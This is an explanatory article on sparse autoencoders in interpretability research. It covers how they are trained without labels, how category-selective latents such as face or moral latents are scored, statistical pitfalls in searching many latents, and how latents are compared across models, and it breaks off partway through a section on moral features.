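# Category-selective features from sparse autoencoders, and how well they align across models

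## What the claim is and the terms it needs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs for interpretability because an SAE's units are often easier to understand one at a time than the larger network's own units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, traces the method back to decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of directions it has learned. A latent is a single unit of the SAE, with its direction and its activation on each input. A feature is the property of the input that people take a latent to stand for.

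When researchers look through a trained dictionary they often come across latents that respond mainly to one category, such as faces, places or moral violations. The claim about these latents has three parts. Nobody used category labels to train the SAE. Some latents follow human categories all the same. And similar latents appear in the dictionaries of other models, which researchers report by saying that the models "align". (Alignment here means correspondence between models. It has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human aims.)

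SAEs are trained without labels, but researchers use labels afterwards to find latents that follow a category. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4 for accurate reconstruction. They then tried every latent as a predictor for each of 61 labelled yes-or-no classification tasks and recorded the best one for each task. On GPT-4, the best latents got better at the tasks as SAE training went on, although the training made no use of the tasks. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) also uses labels only after training, with 600 labelled texts to pick one latent per class and 1,200 others to score it. In all 18 of its settings, the raw coordinates of the SAE's input detected the classes better than the latents did, so finding a latent that follows a category does not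 show that an SAE was needed to detect that category.

The idea that similar latents appear in other models is part of an older debate about universality. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the view that separately trained models converge on the same algorithms, possibly with different internal representations, from strong universality, the view that the representations themselves converge. They find less support for the strong version. The usual evidence for it is similarity scores, which recent studies have found fragile.

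### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the activation vector. In a layer of 768 neurons, this vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons' values. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the view that networks represent features as such directions. If a feature is present with a certain strength, the network adds that strength times the feature's direction to the vector. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Barez and colleagues treat the view as an approximation that holds in some settings, since other researchers have found representations that no single direction captures.

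A layer of 768 neurons has room for exactly 768 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these almost-perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a toy network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

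The pentagon also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. If the first feature's direction lies along the first neuron's axis and the other four follow at steps of 72 degrees, the first neuron responds to the first feature at full strength, to the two neighbouring features at 0.31 of that strength, and negatively to the remaining two. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, because its activity rises for several unrelated things, in this case three. The overlap also interferes with the network's computation, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but this does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

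Superposition happens in toy networks, but this does not establish that it explains polysemantic neurons in large ones. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature, and they note that SAE-family methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

If superposition does occur, comparing two models neuron by neuron, or with the usual summary scores, can be misleading. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks with exactly the same n features, compressed into m neurons by different mixtures. A common score, representational similarity analysis, measures whether pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. They prove that under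 their assumptions this score depends on the mixtures and not on the features. For independent random mixtures it is about m/n when m is much smaller than n, so two networks that each compress the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons would score about 0.1. In their simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could even score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the latter were more heavily compressed. Real networks with similar architectures and training data may well have related mixtures, which the m/n figure does not cover. But the argument is a good reason to unmix the activations first and then compare latents.

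### The autoencoder in symbols

The version of the SAE that matters most here is the TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues. In the notation of Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, it consists of two lines:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_lat))

x_hat = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation vector, with d numbers, and z is the list of latent activations, with L numbers, where L is usually much larger than d. The encoder first subtracts an offset b. It then multiplies by the matrix W_enc, which has one row per latent, so that each latent gets a score for how well the input fits its row. The vector b_lat shifts each score up or down. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets all others to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving activation by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, adds the results together and puts the offset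 back. Ognev and colleagues rescale these columns to a fixed length at every training step, so that the strength of a latent shows up in z alone. (Gao and colleagues leave ReLU out of their equation but apply it in their code. It makes almost no difference, because the k largest scores are nearly always positive anyway.)

A case small enough to do by hand has d = 2, L = 4 and k = 1. Let the four directions point right, up, left and down, as in the toy network with two opposite pairs, and let each row of W_enc equal the matching direction. Take x = (4, 0.6), b = (1, 1), and a shift of −0.2 for every latent. Then x − b = (3, −0.4), and the encoder gives:

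| Latent | Direction | Score | After ReLU | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.8 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3.8, 1). It differs from x by 0.2 in one coordinate and 0.4 in the other, a squared error of 0.20. With k = 2, latent 4 would also be kept and the error would fall to 0.08, but the description would be less sparse.

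Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this squared error small over many inputs. The two equations and the error use no category labels, such as whether x came from a photograph of a face. If latent 1 fires mostly on faces, that is because a direction that faces share was useful for reconstruction.

### Category selectivity

The phrase "category-selective" comes from neuroscience, where it describes neurons or patches of cortex whose average response is much stronger to one category than to others. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, scanned people while they looked at faces and at assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 subjects, a region of the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active for faces. They used the difference in response between faces and objects to locate this region in each person, then ran further tests inside it. Kanwisher (2017),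 in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, credits the paper's influence more to this "functional localizer" method than to the finding itself. Other groups found a counterpart for scenes, the parahippocampal place area. *Mapping the Scene and Object Processing Networks by Intracranial EEG* recounts its history. The same procedure works on artificial networks. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, showed localizer images to a vision network trained on unlabelled photographs and found units (not SAE latents) selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. Selectivity depends on which categories are compared. The "objects" in their localizer set were only cars and guitars, and a unit that responds more to faces than to these might respond just as strongly to dogs, so they checked the units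 again on a second set with more varied objects. A latent is category-selective if it responds much more strongly or more often to one category than to the others tested, and this can be measured in several ways.

### Three questions in one word

An invented example raises the question of what it means to say that latents in two models align. A and B are image encoders, networks that turn a picture into an activation vector. A's vectors have 768 numbers and B's have 1,024. Each encoder has its own SAE with a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 301 in A has no particular connection to latent 301 in B, and there are about 268 million possible pairs. A researcher runs the same 10,000 test images through both encoders, 500 of which show faces. She finds that latent 301 of A and latent 7,212 of B both fire on most of the face images and on few of the other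 9,500, and she reports that the two latents align.

She has found that they respond to much the same inputs, but two latents may fire on the same images and still differ in which images activate them strongly. Ognev and colleagues, who train one dictionary for several language models, therefore test separately whether the models select the same latents and whether the activations rise and fall together.

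The two latents may still stand for different properties. Suppose all 500 face images are portraits with a blurred background, and few of the other images have one. Latent 301 might respond to faces and latent 7,212 to blur, and the test set could hardly tell them apart. A close-up of a flower against a blurred background would separate them, as would a sharp photograph of a crowd. The responses were measured only on the 10,000 test images, but a claim about a property also covers images that nobody has shown the models yet. The method used to name the property matters too. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of methods for language models. One looks at the inputs that activate a latent most, and the other at the output words that the latent's direction favours, so they may suggest different names.

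Even if both latents stand for faces, they may play different roles in their models. A's later layers might use latent 301 to tell one person from another, while B's later layers don't use latent 7,212. This can happen because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, and a direction can account for much of an activation vector without having much influence on what the model does next.

Observing a latent's activations without changing them can reveal much about which inputs activate it and something about which properties it represents, but cannot settle what it does in the model. Such evidence is descriptive, while causal evidence comes from changing a latent and measuring what changes in the model's output. The two usual interventions are ablation, which removes a latent's contribution, and steering, which adds to it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024),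 which trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. For a latent that seems to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, it examines whether the bridge is reliably present in the text when the latent is active, and separately whether intervening on the latent produces relevant behaviour.

Prince and colleagues did both in their vision network. After locating the face-selective units by observation, they set them all to zero and measured how much recognition fell in each of 1,000 image categories, using a classifier they had trained on top of the network. They then did the same for the scene-selective units. The two patterns of decline had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation over all pairs of domains was 0.02. This shows that the groups also contribute to recognizing different categories, which the localizer could not show by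 itself because it measures only which images the units respond to.

Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" only for something that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that standard, latents 301 and 7,212 are only candidates until an intervention shows that they are causally relevant. They also point out that if steering along one direction makes a language model refuse requests, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

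## Training a sparse autoencoder without category labels

The researcher has to train an SAE on each of encoders A and B before she can look for face latents. She chooses which activations to train on, how many latents the dictionary has, and how many can be active at once. None of this requires category labels, but her choices affect whether a face latent appears and how closely its activation matches the presence of faces.

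### Layer and tokens

The research question usually determines the model, so the first choice is which layer to use. In vision networks, late layers are better for finding broad categories. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. They used photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, and compared the latents with WordNet, which arranges those classes in a hierarchy. At layer 24 of 40, most latents fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. At layer 36, there were 90 latents that each fired on exactly the classes in a broader WordNet group, such as whales or woodwind instruments.

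An SAE trained on too early a layer can still give an excellent reconstruction. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, trained SAEs at five depths of DeiT-III, an image classifier, on the CLS token, a vector that gathers information about the whole image. At the two earliest depths, the SAEs explained over 99.9% of the variance, but only 0.07% and 0.15% of their 24,576 latents ever fired (about 17 and 37), compared with 14.1% at the last layer. Presumably the CLS token holds little information about the particular image at the early depths, so there is little to reconstruct.

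An SAE can also be trained on patch tokens instead of the CLS token. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, 196 in a common setup, and keeps one vector for each. The CLS token suits questions about whole images, such as whether a picture shows a face. Patch tokens show where in the picture a latent fires and supply far more training vectors. In Zhang's comparison, an SAE trained on the CLS token explained 99.3% of the variance, and one trained on patches explained 94.7%. But about 86% of the latents in the CLS-trained SAE were dead, meaning they never fired, compared with 37% in the SAE trained on all tokens. Training on a narrower set of tokens doesn't always improve reconstruction. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) describes SAEs trained only on DINOv2's register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch, or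 only on patches with unusually large activations. Both reconstructed the direction of the original vectors less well than SAEs trained on the full token sets.

With patch tokens, the researcher also has to turn 196 activations into one number per image. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest, so a single stray activation can set the value for the whole image. If a face latent fired by mistake on 1% of patches, and these errors were independent, it would fire by mistake somewhere in 86% of images. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a latent that looks selective on patches may still look unselective on images.

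In language models, SAEs usually train on every token position, but a researcher testing for a category has to choose which positions to use. A moral violation, for example, is a property of a whole sentence or story. Most language models read from left to right, so the activation at an early word cannot reflect how the story ends. The activation at the last token can, but if every test passage ends in a full stop, it may depend heavily on the full stop. Averaging over positions avoids this problem but dilutes a latent that fires on only one or two words.

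### Training data, width and the number of active latents

The training inputs should resemble what the model normally processes. For this reason, *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to the orientation of lines, trains its SAEs on natural photographs, although it tests the models on striped patterns. Explained variance falls on test images that the training data match poorly. The data also limit which properties an SAE can separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably distinguish two features that always occur together in the training activations. An SAE trained only on faces against blurred backgrounds may therefore have one latent for the combination.

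A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but it is also more likely to contain a latent that fits a category by accident. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image encoders. They matched latents to labelled attributes, then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. For TopK SAEs trained on bird photographs, the matches improved up to 2,048 latents, while the responses to the edits peaked at a small width and then got much worse. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths. Their numbers may not carry over to the 16,384 latents of A and B, because the best width depended on the images and the type of SAE. Explained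 variance is little help in choosing a width, since it hardly changed between 12,288 and 49,152 latents in Zhang's SAEs.

Setting the number of active latents, k, too low is more clearly harmful than setting it too high. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with k = 11 recovered the features. With k = 5, every latent mixed features that tended to occur together. This SAE still had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features limited to 5 active latents (4.88), so training favors mixed features over the true ones when k is too low. With k = 18, some latents were wrong but many were still correct. Similarly, if faces and neckties often appear together, a low k can put some of the face direction into a necktie latent.

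Nobody knows the right k for a real model, and published values differ widely. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports 300 to 700 active latents per patch in CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, against 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. Those figures partly reflect how strongly the training penalized activity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several values of k and measuring the average similarity between latents' directions, which requires no labels. The similarity should rise when latents mix the same features. In two language models it rose sharply as k fell below about 200, which was also roughly where the SAEs did best on labelled tasks. The curves can be flat over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out a k that is far too low than at finding the best one.

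### Types of SAE

The types differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents small.

| Type | Rule | In its favour | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations | Simple, and the number of active latents varies with the input | Activations come out too small |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations for each input | Sets k directly, so two models can have the same k | A plain image gets as many latents as a crowded one |
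| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch, k per input on average | Crowded images can use more latents | Needs a fixed threshold after training, or an image's latents would depend on its batch |
| JumpReLU | Learns a separate threshold for each latent | Copes better when k is too high | Controls the number of active latents only indirectly |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries, combined with one of the rules above | Protects general latents from specific ones | Costs more computation |

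An L1 penalty shrinks activations below the values that give the best reconstruction. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and its best activation for reconstruction is 3. With a penalty of 0.4 times the activation z, training minimizes (3 − z)² + 0.4z, which is smallest at z = 2.8. The latent still fires on the same images, except where its activation was so weak that the penalty can reduce it to zero.

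### Why a category can get its own latent

An SAE has to use its k active latents where they reduce the reconstruction error most. Suppose that 5% of the images used to train A's SAE show faces, and that each face adds the same component, three units long, to the activation vector. Leaving it out adds 9 to the squared error of every face image, or 0.45 averaged over all images. Suppose also that a particular model of car appears in one image in a thousand and adds a component six units long. Leaving that out adds 36 to the squared error of each of those images, but only 0.036 on average. A face latent therefore reduces the average error over twelve times as much as a latent for the car, and it uses only one of the k places on each face image.

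If all images shared the component, the SAE would not need a latent for it, because the offset b could supply it. So the properties most likely to get latents are common but not universal, and have a large effect on the activation vector. Many familiar categories fit this description, as do blurred backgrounds and white borders. The argument also depends on the encoder already representing faces by a shared component, since training the SAE cannot create one.

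A sparse autoencoder can learn categories without labels even when it isn't trained to reconstruct its input. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, removed the decoder and the reconstruction error and made the units compete to account for each input. After training on digits, the units resembled whole digits. This suggests that categories can emerge because the inputs already fall into clusters, although digits form clearer clusters than most data.

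### Why it may not

The SAE may have several latents for different types of face and no general face latent. This is called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary uses several latents for a category that a smaller one covers with a single latent. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and with a small l in an SAE for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. If A's SAE split faces evenly into five types, a search for a single face latent would find one that fires on only about 100 of the 500 face images. Splitting is easy to detect because the latents together cover the category.

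A concept can also be spread over several latents because it has more than one dimension. For example, a face can turn left or right and also up or down. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structuring Sparsity* with artificial activations built from curved shapes such as circles and spheres. The best-matching latent of a TopK SAE explained about 53% of the variance of each shape. Methods that select whole groups of directions explained 93% to 97%.

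Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one feature implies another, as a bearded face implies a face. Suppose a bearded face adds three units along the face direction and two along a perpendicular beard direction. Separate face and beard latents would take up two of the k places, while a single latent pointing along the sum of the two components would take up one and reconstruct them just as well. The SAE can therefore put the face component into the beard latent and keep the face latent off whenever there is a beard. If 100 of the 500 test faces are bearded, the face latent then fires on at most 400, and looking at its strongest examples would not reveal the gap. B's SAE might instead absorb children's faces. If there are 100 of those, the two face latents would fire together on at most 300 images, even if both encoders represented faces identically.

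Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it merged the two as described. In Gemma they found a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the width or k did not remove it.

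Matryoshka SAEs address this problem by training nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation. In a version of A's SAE, the first 1,024 latents might have to reconstruct it alone, then the first 4,096, then all 16,384. A beard latent outside the first 1,024 is unavailable for the first reconstruction, so a face latent within that group has to fire on bearded faces too. The method does not prevent absorption when both latents are in the same group. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary SAE absorbed the general feature but the Matryoshka SAE did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the method substantially reduced absorption and splitting on Gemma 2 2B but did not eliminate them.

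Dead latents, which never reach the top k in a TopK SAE, shrink the usable dictionary. They have no effect on the reconstruction, so training on the reconstruction error does not change them. A common remedy, which *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses, is to add a second loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Zhang also used such a term, but 68% to 86% of the latents were still dead.

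### What "without labels" leaves in

An SAE trained without labels can still find categories that come from labels used earlier, most clearly when the image model was trained as a classifier, as DeiT-III was. DeiT-III's last layer has to make the ImageNet classes easy to separate, so an SAE trained on that layer is likely to find directions that reflect those classes. A killer-whale latent would be unsurprising, because killer whale is an ImageNet class. ImageNet has no face class, so a face latent would be more interesting, though it might still have developed because faces help to recognize some of the classes.

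CLIP learned by matching images with their captions. It had no fixed list of classes, but people write captions about things they find worth naming, including faces, beaches and weddings. If two CLIP-like models share a category, it may be because both learned from English descriptions.

DINO and its successor DINOv2 use neither class labels nor captions, which makes them the better test of whether categories emerge from images alone. They learn to give similar representations to different crops of the same image. However, people still chose the training images. The original DINO trained on ImageNet photographs with the labels removed, and many of these have one main object, so two crops often show parts of the same thing. For DINOv2, Meta's researchers gathered web images that resembled those in curated collections, including ImageNet.

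The SAE's own training images can have the same effect. Olson and colleagues trained one classifier on DINOv2's activations and another on its SAE latents. The classifier trained on the latents was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 83.8% against 83.2%. They suspect that training the SAE on ImageNet made ImageNet's classes easier to predict. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images for each of 1,000 kinds of object, so those kinds appear far more regularly in the SAE's training images than they would in a random sample of photographs.

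Labels can also influence the choice of training settings. Klotz and colleagues set k to 32 in most of their SAEs because that was the average number of labelled attributes in their bird photographs. This is reasonable in a study of how well latents match labels. But a researcher who picks the k or the width that gives the best face latent has used the face labels, and should report the result on images she didn't use to make that choice. Because she is looking for faces, she also won't count other latents that may follow equally consistent properties that have no name.

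### Checks before looking for categories

The first figure to report is explained variance, measured on images that the SAE has not seen:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x_hat‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x_mean‖²)

Here x_mean is the average activation vector, so an SAE that returned the average for every image would score zero. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) instead reports one minus this score, the fraction of variance unexplained. There is no agreed threshold for a good score. Zhang's main SAE reached 99%, while the best in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* reached 81%.

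Reports should also give the share of dead latents. Suppose autoencoders A and B each have about 16,400 latents, and 80% of A's are dead but only 20% of B's. A then has about 3,300 working latents and B about 13,100, so most of B's working latents could not have a one-to-one partner among A's, however similar the encoders were.

The third check is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it performs. For example, a ten-class classifier on top of A might be right on 80% of images normally, on 78% with the reconstruction, and on 10% with the average activation. The SAE has then preserved 68 of the 70 percentage points that depended on the activation. This check can reveal a loss that explained variance misses, because a direction with little variance may strongly affect the model's output. Gao and colleagues did this with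 GPT-4 and an SAE of 16 million latents. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The check changes the whole activation at once, so it doesn't measure the role of any single latent.

An SAE that fails these checks is a poor basis for claims about the model, but one that passes them does not necessarily have meaningful latents. Chiaburu and colleagues compared standard measures, including reconstruction quality and sparsity, with a score for how well a language model could predict a latent's activations from a verbal description. The standard measures did not correlate with that score or with one another.

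Two SAEs used to compare models should also fit their models about equally well. Zhang compared DeiT-III with its fine-tuned and pruned versions. SAEs trained with the same settings explained 99% of the variance for the original model and 94% to 96% for the others. Zhang warns that differences between the SAEs' latents partly reflect how well each SAE fits.

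## Deciding whether a feature is selective for a category

With an SAE trained on each encoder, the researcher can compare every latent's activations with the labels of her 10,000 test images. Latent 301 of encoder A fires on 450 of the 500 face images and on 95 of the other 9,500. She could use any of several scores to decide from these counts whether the latent is selective for faces, and they don't always give the same answer.

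### Scores for a single latent

Studies of brains and of artificial networks often take the difference between two average responses and divide it by their spread. Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, use this score, Cohen's d, for single units:

d = (m1 − m2) / sqrt((s1² + s2²) / 2)

Here m1 and s1 are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on images of the category, and m2 and s2 are the same for the control images. They count a unit as selective if d is at least 0.85, which they describe as a strong effect. If latent 301 has the same activation whenever it fires, its d is 3.98.

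A related score, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from research on how well people detect faint signals. It needs only the hit rate (the share of face images on which the latent fires) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other images on which it fires):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For latent 301 the rates are 0.90 and 0.01, so d′ = 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. The formula assumes that the evidence behind each response follows one of two normal curves of equal width. This assumption fits an SAE latent poorly because the latent is exactly zero on most images.

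Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of face images among all images on which the latent fires, here 450 out of 545, or 0.83. Two more invented latents show how far the scores can diverge. A narrow one fires on 100 face images and nothing else, and a loose one fires on 200 face images and 475 others. Each again has a single activation strength.

| Latent | Recall | Precision | Precision if half the images are faces | d | d′ |
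|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 3.98 | 3.61 |
| Narrow | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | infinite |
| Loose | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

The narrow latent fails the 0.85 cut-off even though it fires only on faces, while the loose one passes even though 70% of the images it fires on contain no face. For many purposes, a researcher who relied on d alone would keep the wrong latent. They would also miss most cases of feature splitting, where each latent covers only part of a category.

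Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common faces are in the test set. If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of images that show faces, then:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

On the researcher's test set, p is 0.05. On a set with 5,000 faces and 5,000 other images, latent 301 would fire on 4,500 faces and 50 other images, so its precision would rise to 0.99. In a collection where one image in a thousand shows a face, the same latent's precision would fall to about 0.08. A reported precision therefore means little without p, and the precision of two models' latents can be compared only if p was the same for both.

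Precision and recall also need a threshold for what counts as firing, but average precision does not. The researcher ranks all images by activation, walks down the list, notes the precision so far at each face image, and averages these values over all the faces. If a set of five images has faces at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the values are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 0.92. Unlike the counts, this score reflects how strong the false alarms are. For latent 301, the precision averaged over the 450 faces on which it fires would be 1.00 if its 95 false alarms were all weaker than its responses to faces, and 0.63 if they were all stronger. Average precision still depends on p, because a random ranking scores about 0.05 on the researcher's test set and about 0.5 on the balanced one. It also needs a rule for ties, since the 50 missed faces share an activation of zero with 9,405 other images.

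### Several categories at once

All of these scores compare one category with everything else. For a set of categories, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted a measure called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which other researchers had devised for neurons. They call the SAE version SAE-LAPE. For each language k it takes the share of tokens on which a latent fires, p_k, and divides it by the sum over all languages to get q_k. The score is the entropy of the result:

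LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

A latent that fires in only one language has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally often in all of them has the maximum entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of languages. The same formula works for image categories. A latent that fires on 90% of faces and on 1% each of places, tools and cars has an entropy of 0.18, against a maximum of 1.39.

A latent that fires on 0.09% of faces and 0.001% of each of the others has the same entropy, because the division removes information about how often it fires. Andrylie and colleagues therefore also require a latent to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text examples in at least one language, and to fire at less than half the rate for that language in every other language. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, 540 of about two million latents met these conditions for one of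 15 languages. The conditions make sense for a language, which is present throughout a text, but they would exclude a latent for a topic that comes up once in a page.

Entropy also depends on the choice of categories. If the researcher replaced cars with human bodies, and the latent fired on 60% of those because many of the pictures include a head, its entropy would rise from 0.18 to 0.74. LAPE counts only whether a latent fires, so it doesn't distinguish a strong response from a weak one.

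### Why the strongest examples mislead

A common shortcut is to look at the 20 or so images that activate a latent most and name the latent after what they have in common. Suppose the loose latent in the table responds most strongly to faces. Its top 20 images would all be faces, so looking at them wouldn't reveal the 475 other images on which it fires or the 300 faces on which it doesn't.

Even when the top images represent the latent fairly, they usually share more than one property. Khosla and Wehbe (2026) point out in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* that when a set of natural photographs strongly activates a patch of human cortex, several properties could explain the response, such as a color, a shape or a kind of object. The more complex the photographs are, the harder it is to choose among these explanations.

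Automated descriptions of latents can also be mostly right but too narrow. Andrylie and colleagues asked one language model to describe each latent from examples that activate it, and another to predict from the description whether new examples would activate it. On average, 85% of the examples the second model picked activated the latent, but it picked only 64% of the examples that did. It is safer to draw examples from every level of activation, including zero, and to score the proposed category on all of them.

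### Searching thousands of latents

The researcher found latent 301 by scoring 16,384 latents and keeping the best, and a search that large produces some high scores by chance. If no latent were selective and each score were a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the probability of a latent exceeding z = 3 would be 0.00135. About 22 latents would then exceed it, and the best would typically score about 4.

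The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false positive among 16,384 latents to 5%, she allows each test a false-positive probability of 0.05 / 16,384, or about 3 in a million, which corresponds to a threshold of about z = 4.5. If she also searched 61 categories, she would run about a million tests, and the threshold would rise to about 5.3. A common alternative, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the latents she keeps, so she keeps more of the truly selective ones.

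A latent can pass such a threshold and still be only weakly selective, because a large test set makes even trivial differences significant. With 500 faces and 9,500 other images, z = 4.5 corresponds to a d of only about 0.2 (if the two groups have equal spread). With only 10 images of each kind, the highest d among 16,384 unselective latents would be about 1.8 by chance, twice the cut-off for a strong effect. The risk of mistaking a chance result for selectivity when searching many latents is therefore greatest for rare categories with few labelled examples.

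The simplest protection against selecting latents by luck is to select them on one half of the images and score them on the other. A latent selected only by luck has an expected z of zero on the second half. Latent 301, whose d is 3.98, should score about the same on both. Each half has only 250 faces, so the estimates are about 1.4 times as uncertain as they would be with all the images. Near-duplicates, such as several photos of the same person, should stay in the same half, or the same chance effects will appear in both.

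### The category and what comes with it

Splitting the data doesn't rule out properties that accompany the category throughout the dataset. If all the face images have blurred backgrounds, those in both halves do. The researcher needs images with all four combinations of face and blur, because a latent may respond only when both are present, and she would need both a sharp crowd scene and a blurred flower to detect that. To test for texture, she could cut each face image into small squares and shuffle them, which keeps most of the skin and hair but breaks up the face. Shuffling also adds sharp edges, so she should shuffle the non-face images too.

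In text, the property that accompanies a category may be a single word or the alphabet. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether the units that LAPE and SAE-LAPE select for a language follow the language or its script. They rewrote sentences from Hindi and other languages in Latin letters and ran the selection again. They then measured the overlap between the old and new sets of units, as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was mostly below 0.3 for both neurons and SAE latents. The units for romanized text also barely overlapped with those for English. When they shuffled the word order instead, the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, though several languages in the Latin script lost more of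 their latents.

A latent that scores as selective for Hindi may mostly respond to the Devanagari script. Overlap between selected sets is a coarse measure, because a latent that falls slightly below one of the selection thresholds counts as lost. But with the same thresholds, shuffling the words left far more latents selected than changing the script did, so the thresholds alone are unlikely to explain the effect of the script.

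### Moral features in 14 models

The same problem arises with a more abstract category, morality. The incomplete sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", given to a language model to complete, concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A latent that activates on it could be responding to any of these. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tried to separate them in 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They had 14 SAE dictionaries, for seven of the models.

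They began with the usual kind of search, using pairs of prompts that differ in wording and call for opposite answers. They looked for latents whose activation differs more between the two prompts when the pair is moral than when it is about something neutral, such as the weather. This search found between 37 and 222 apparently moral latents per dictionary. They found far fewer when they compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms, such as good manners or prudence. That drop alone would suggest that most of the latents represent judging conduct by some norm, moral or not.

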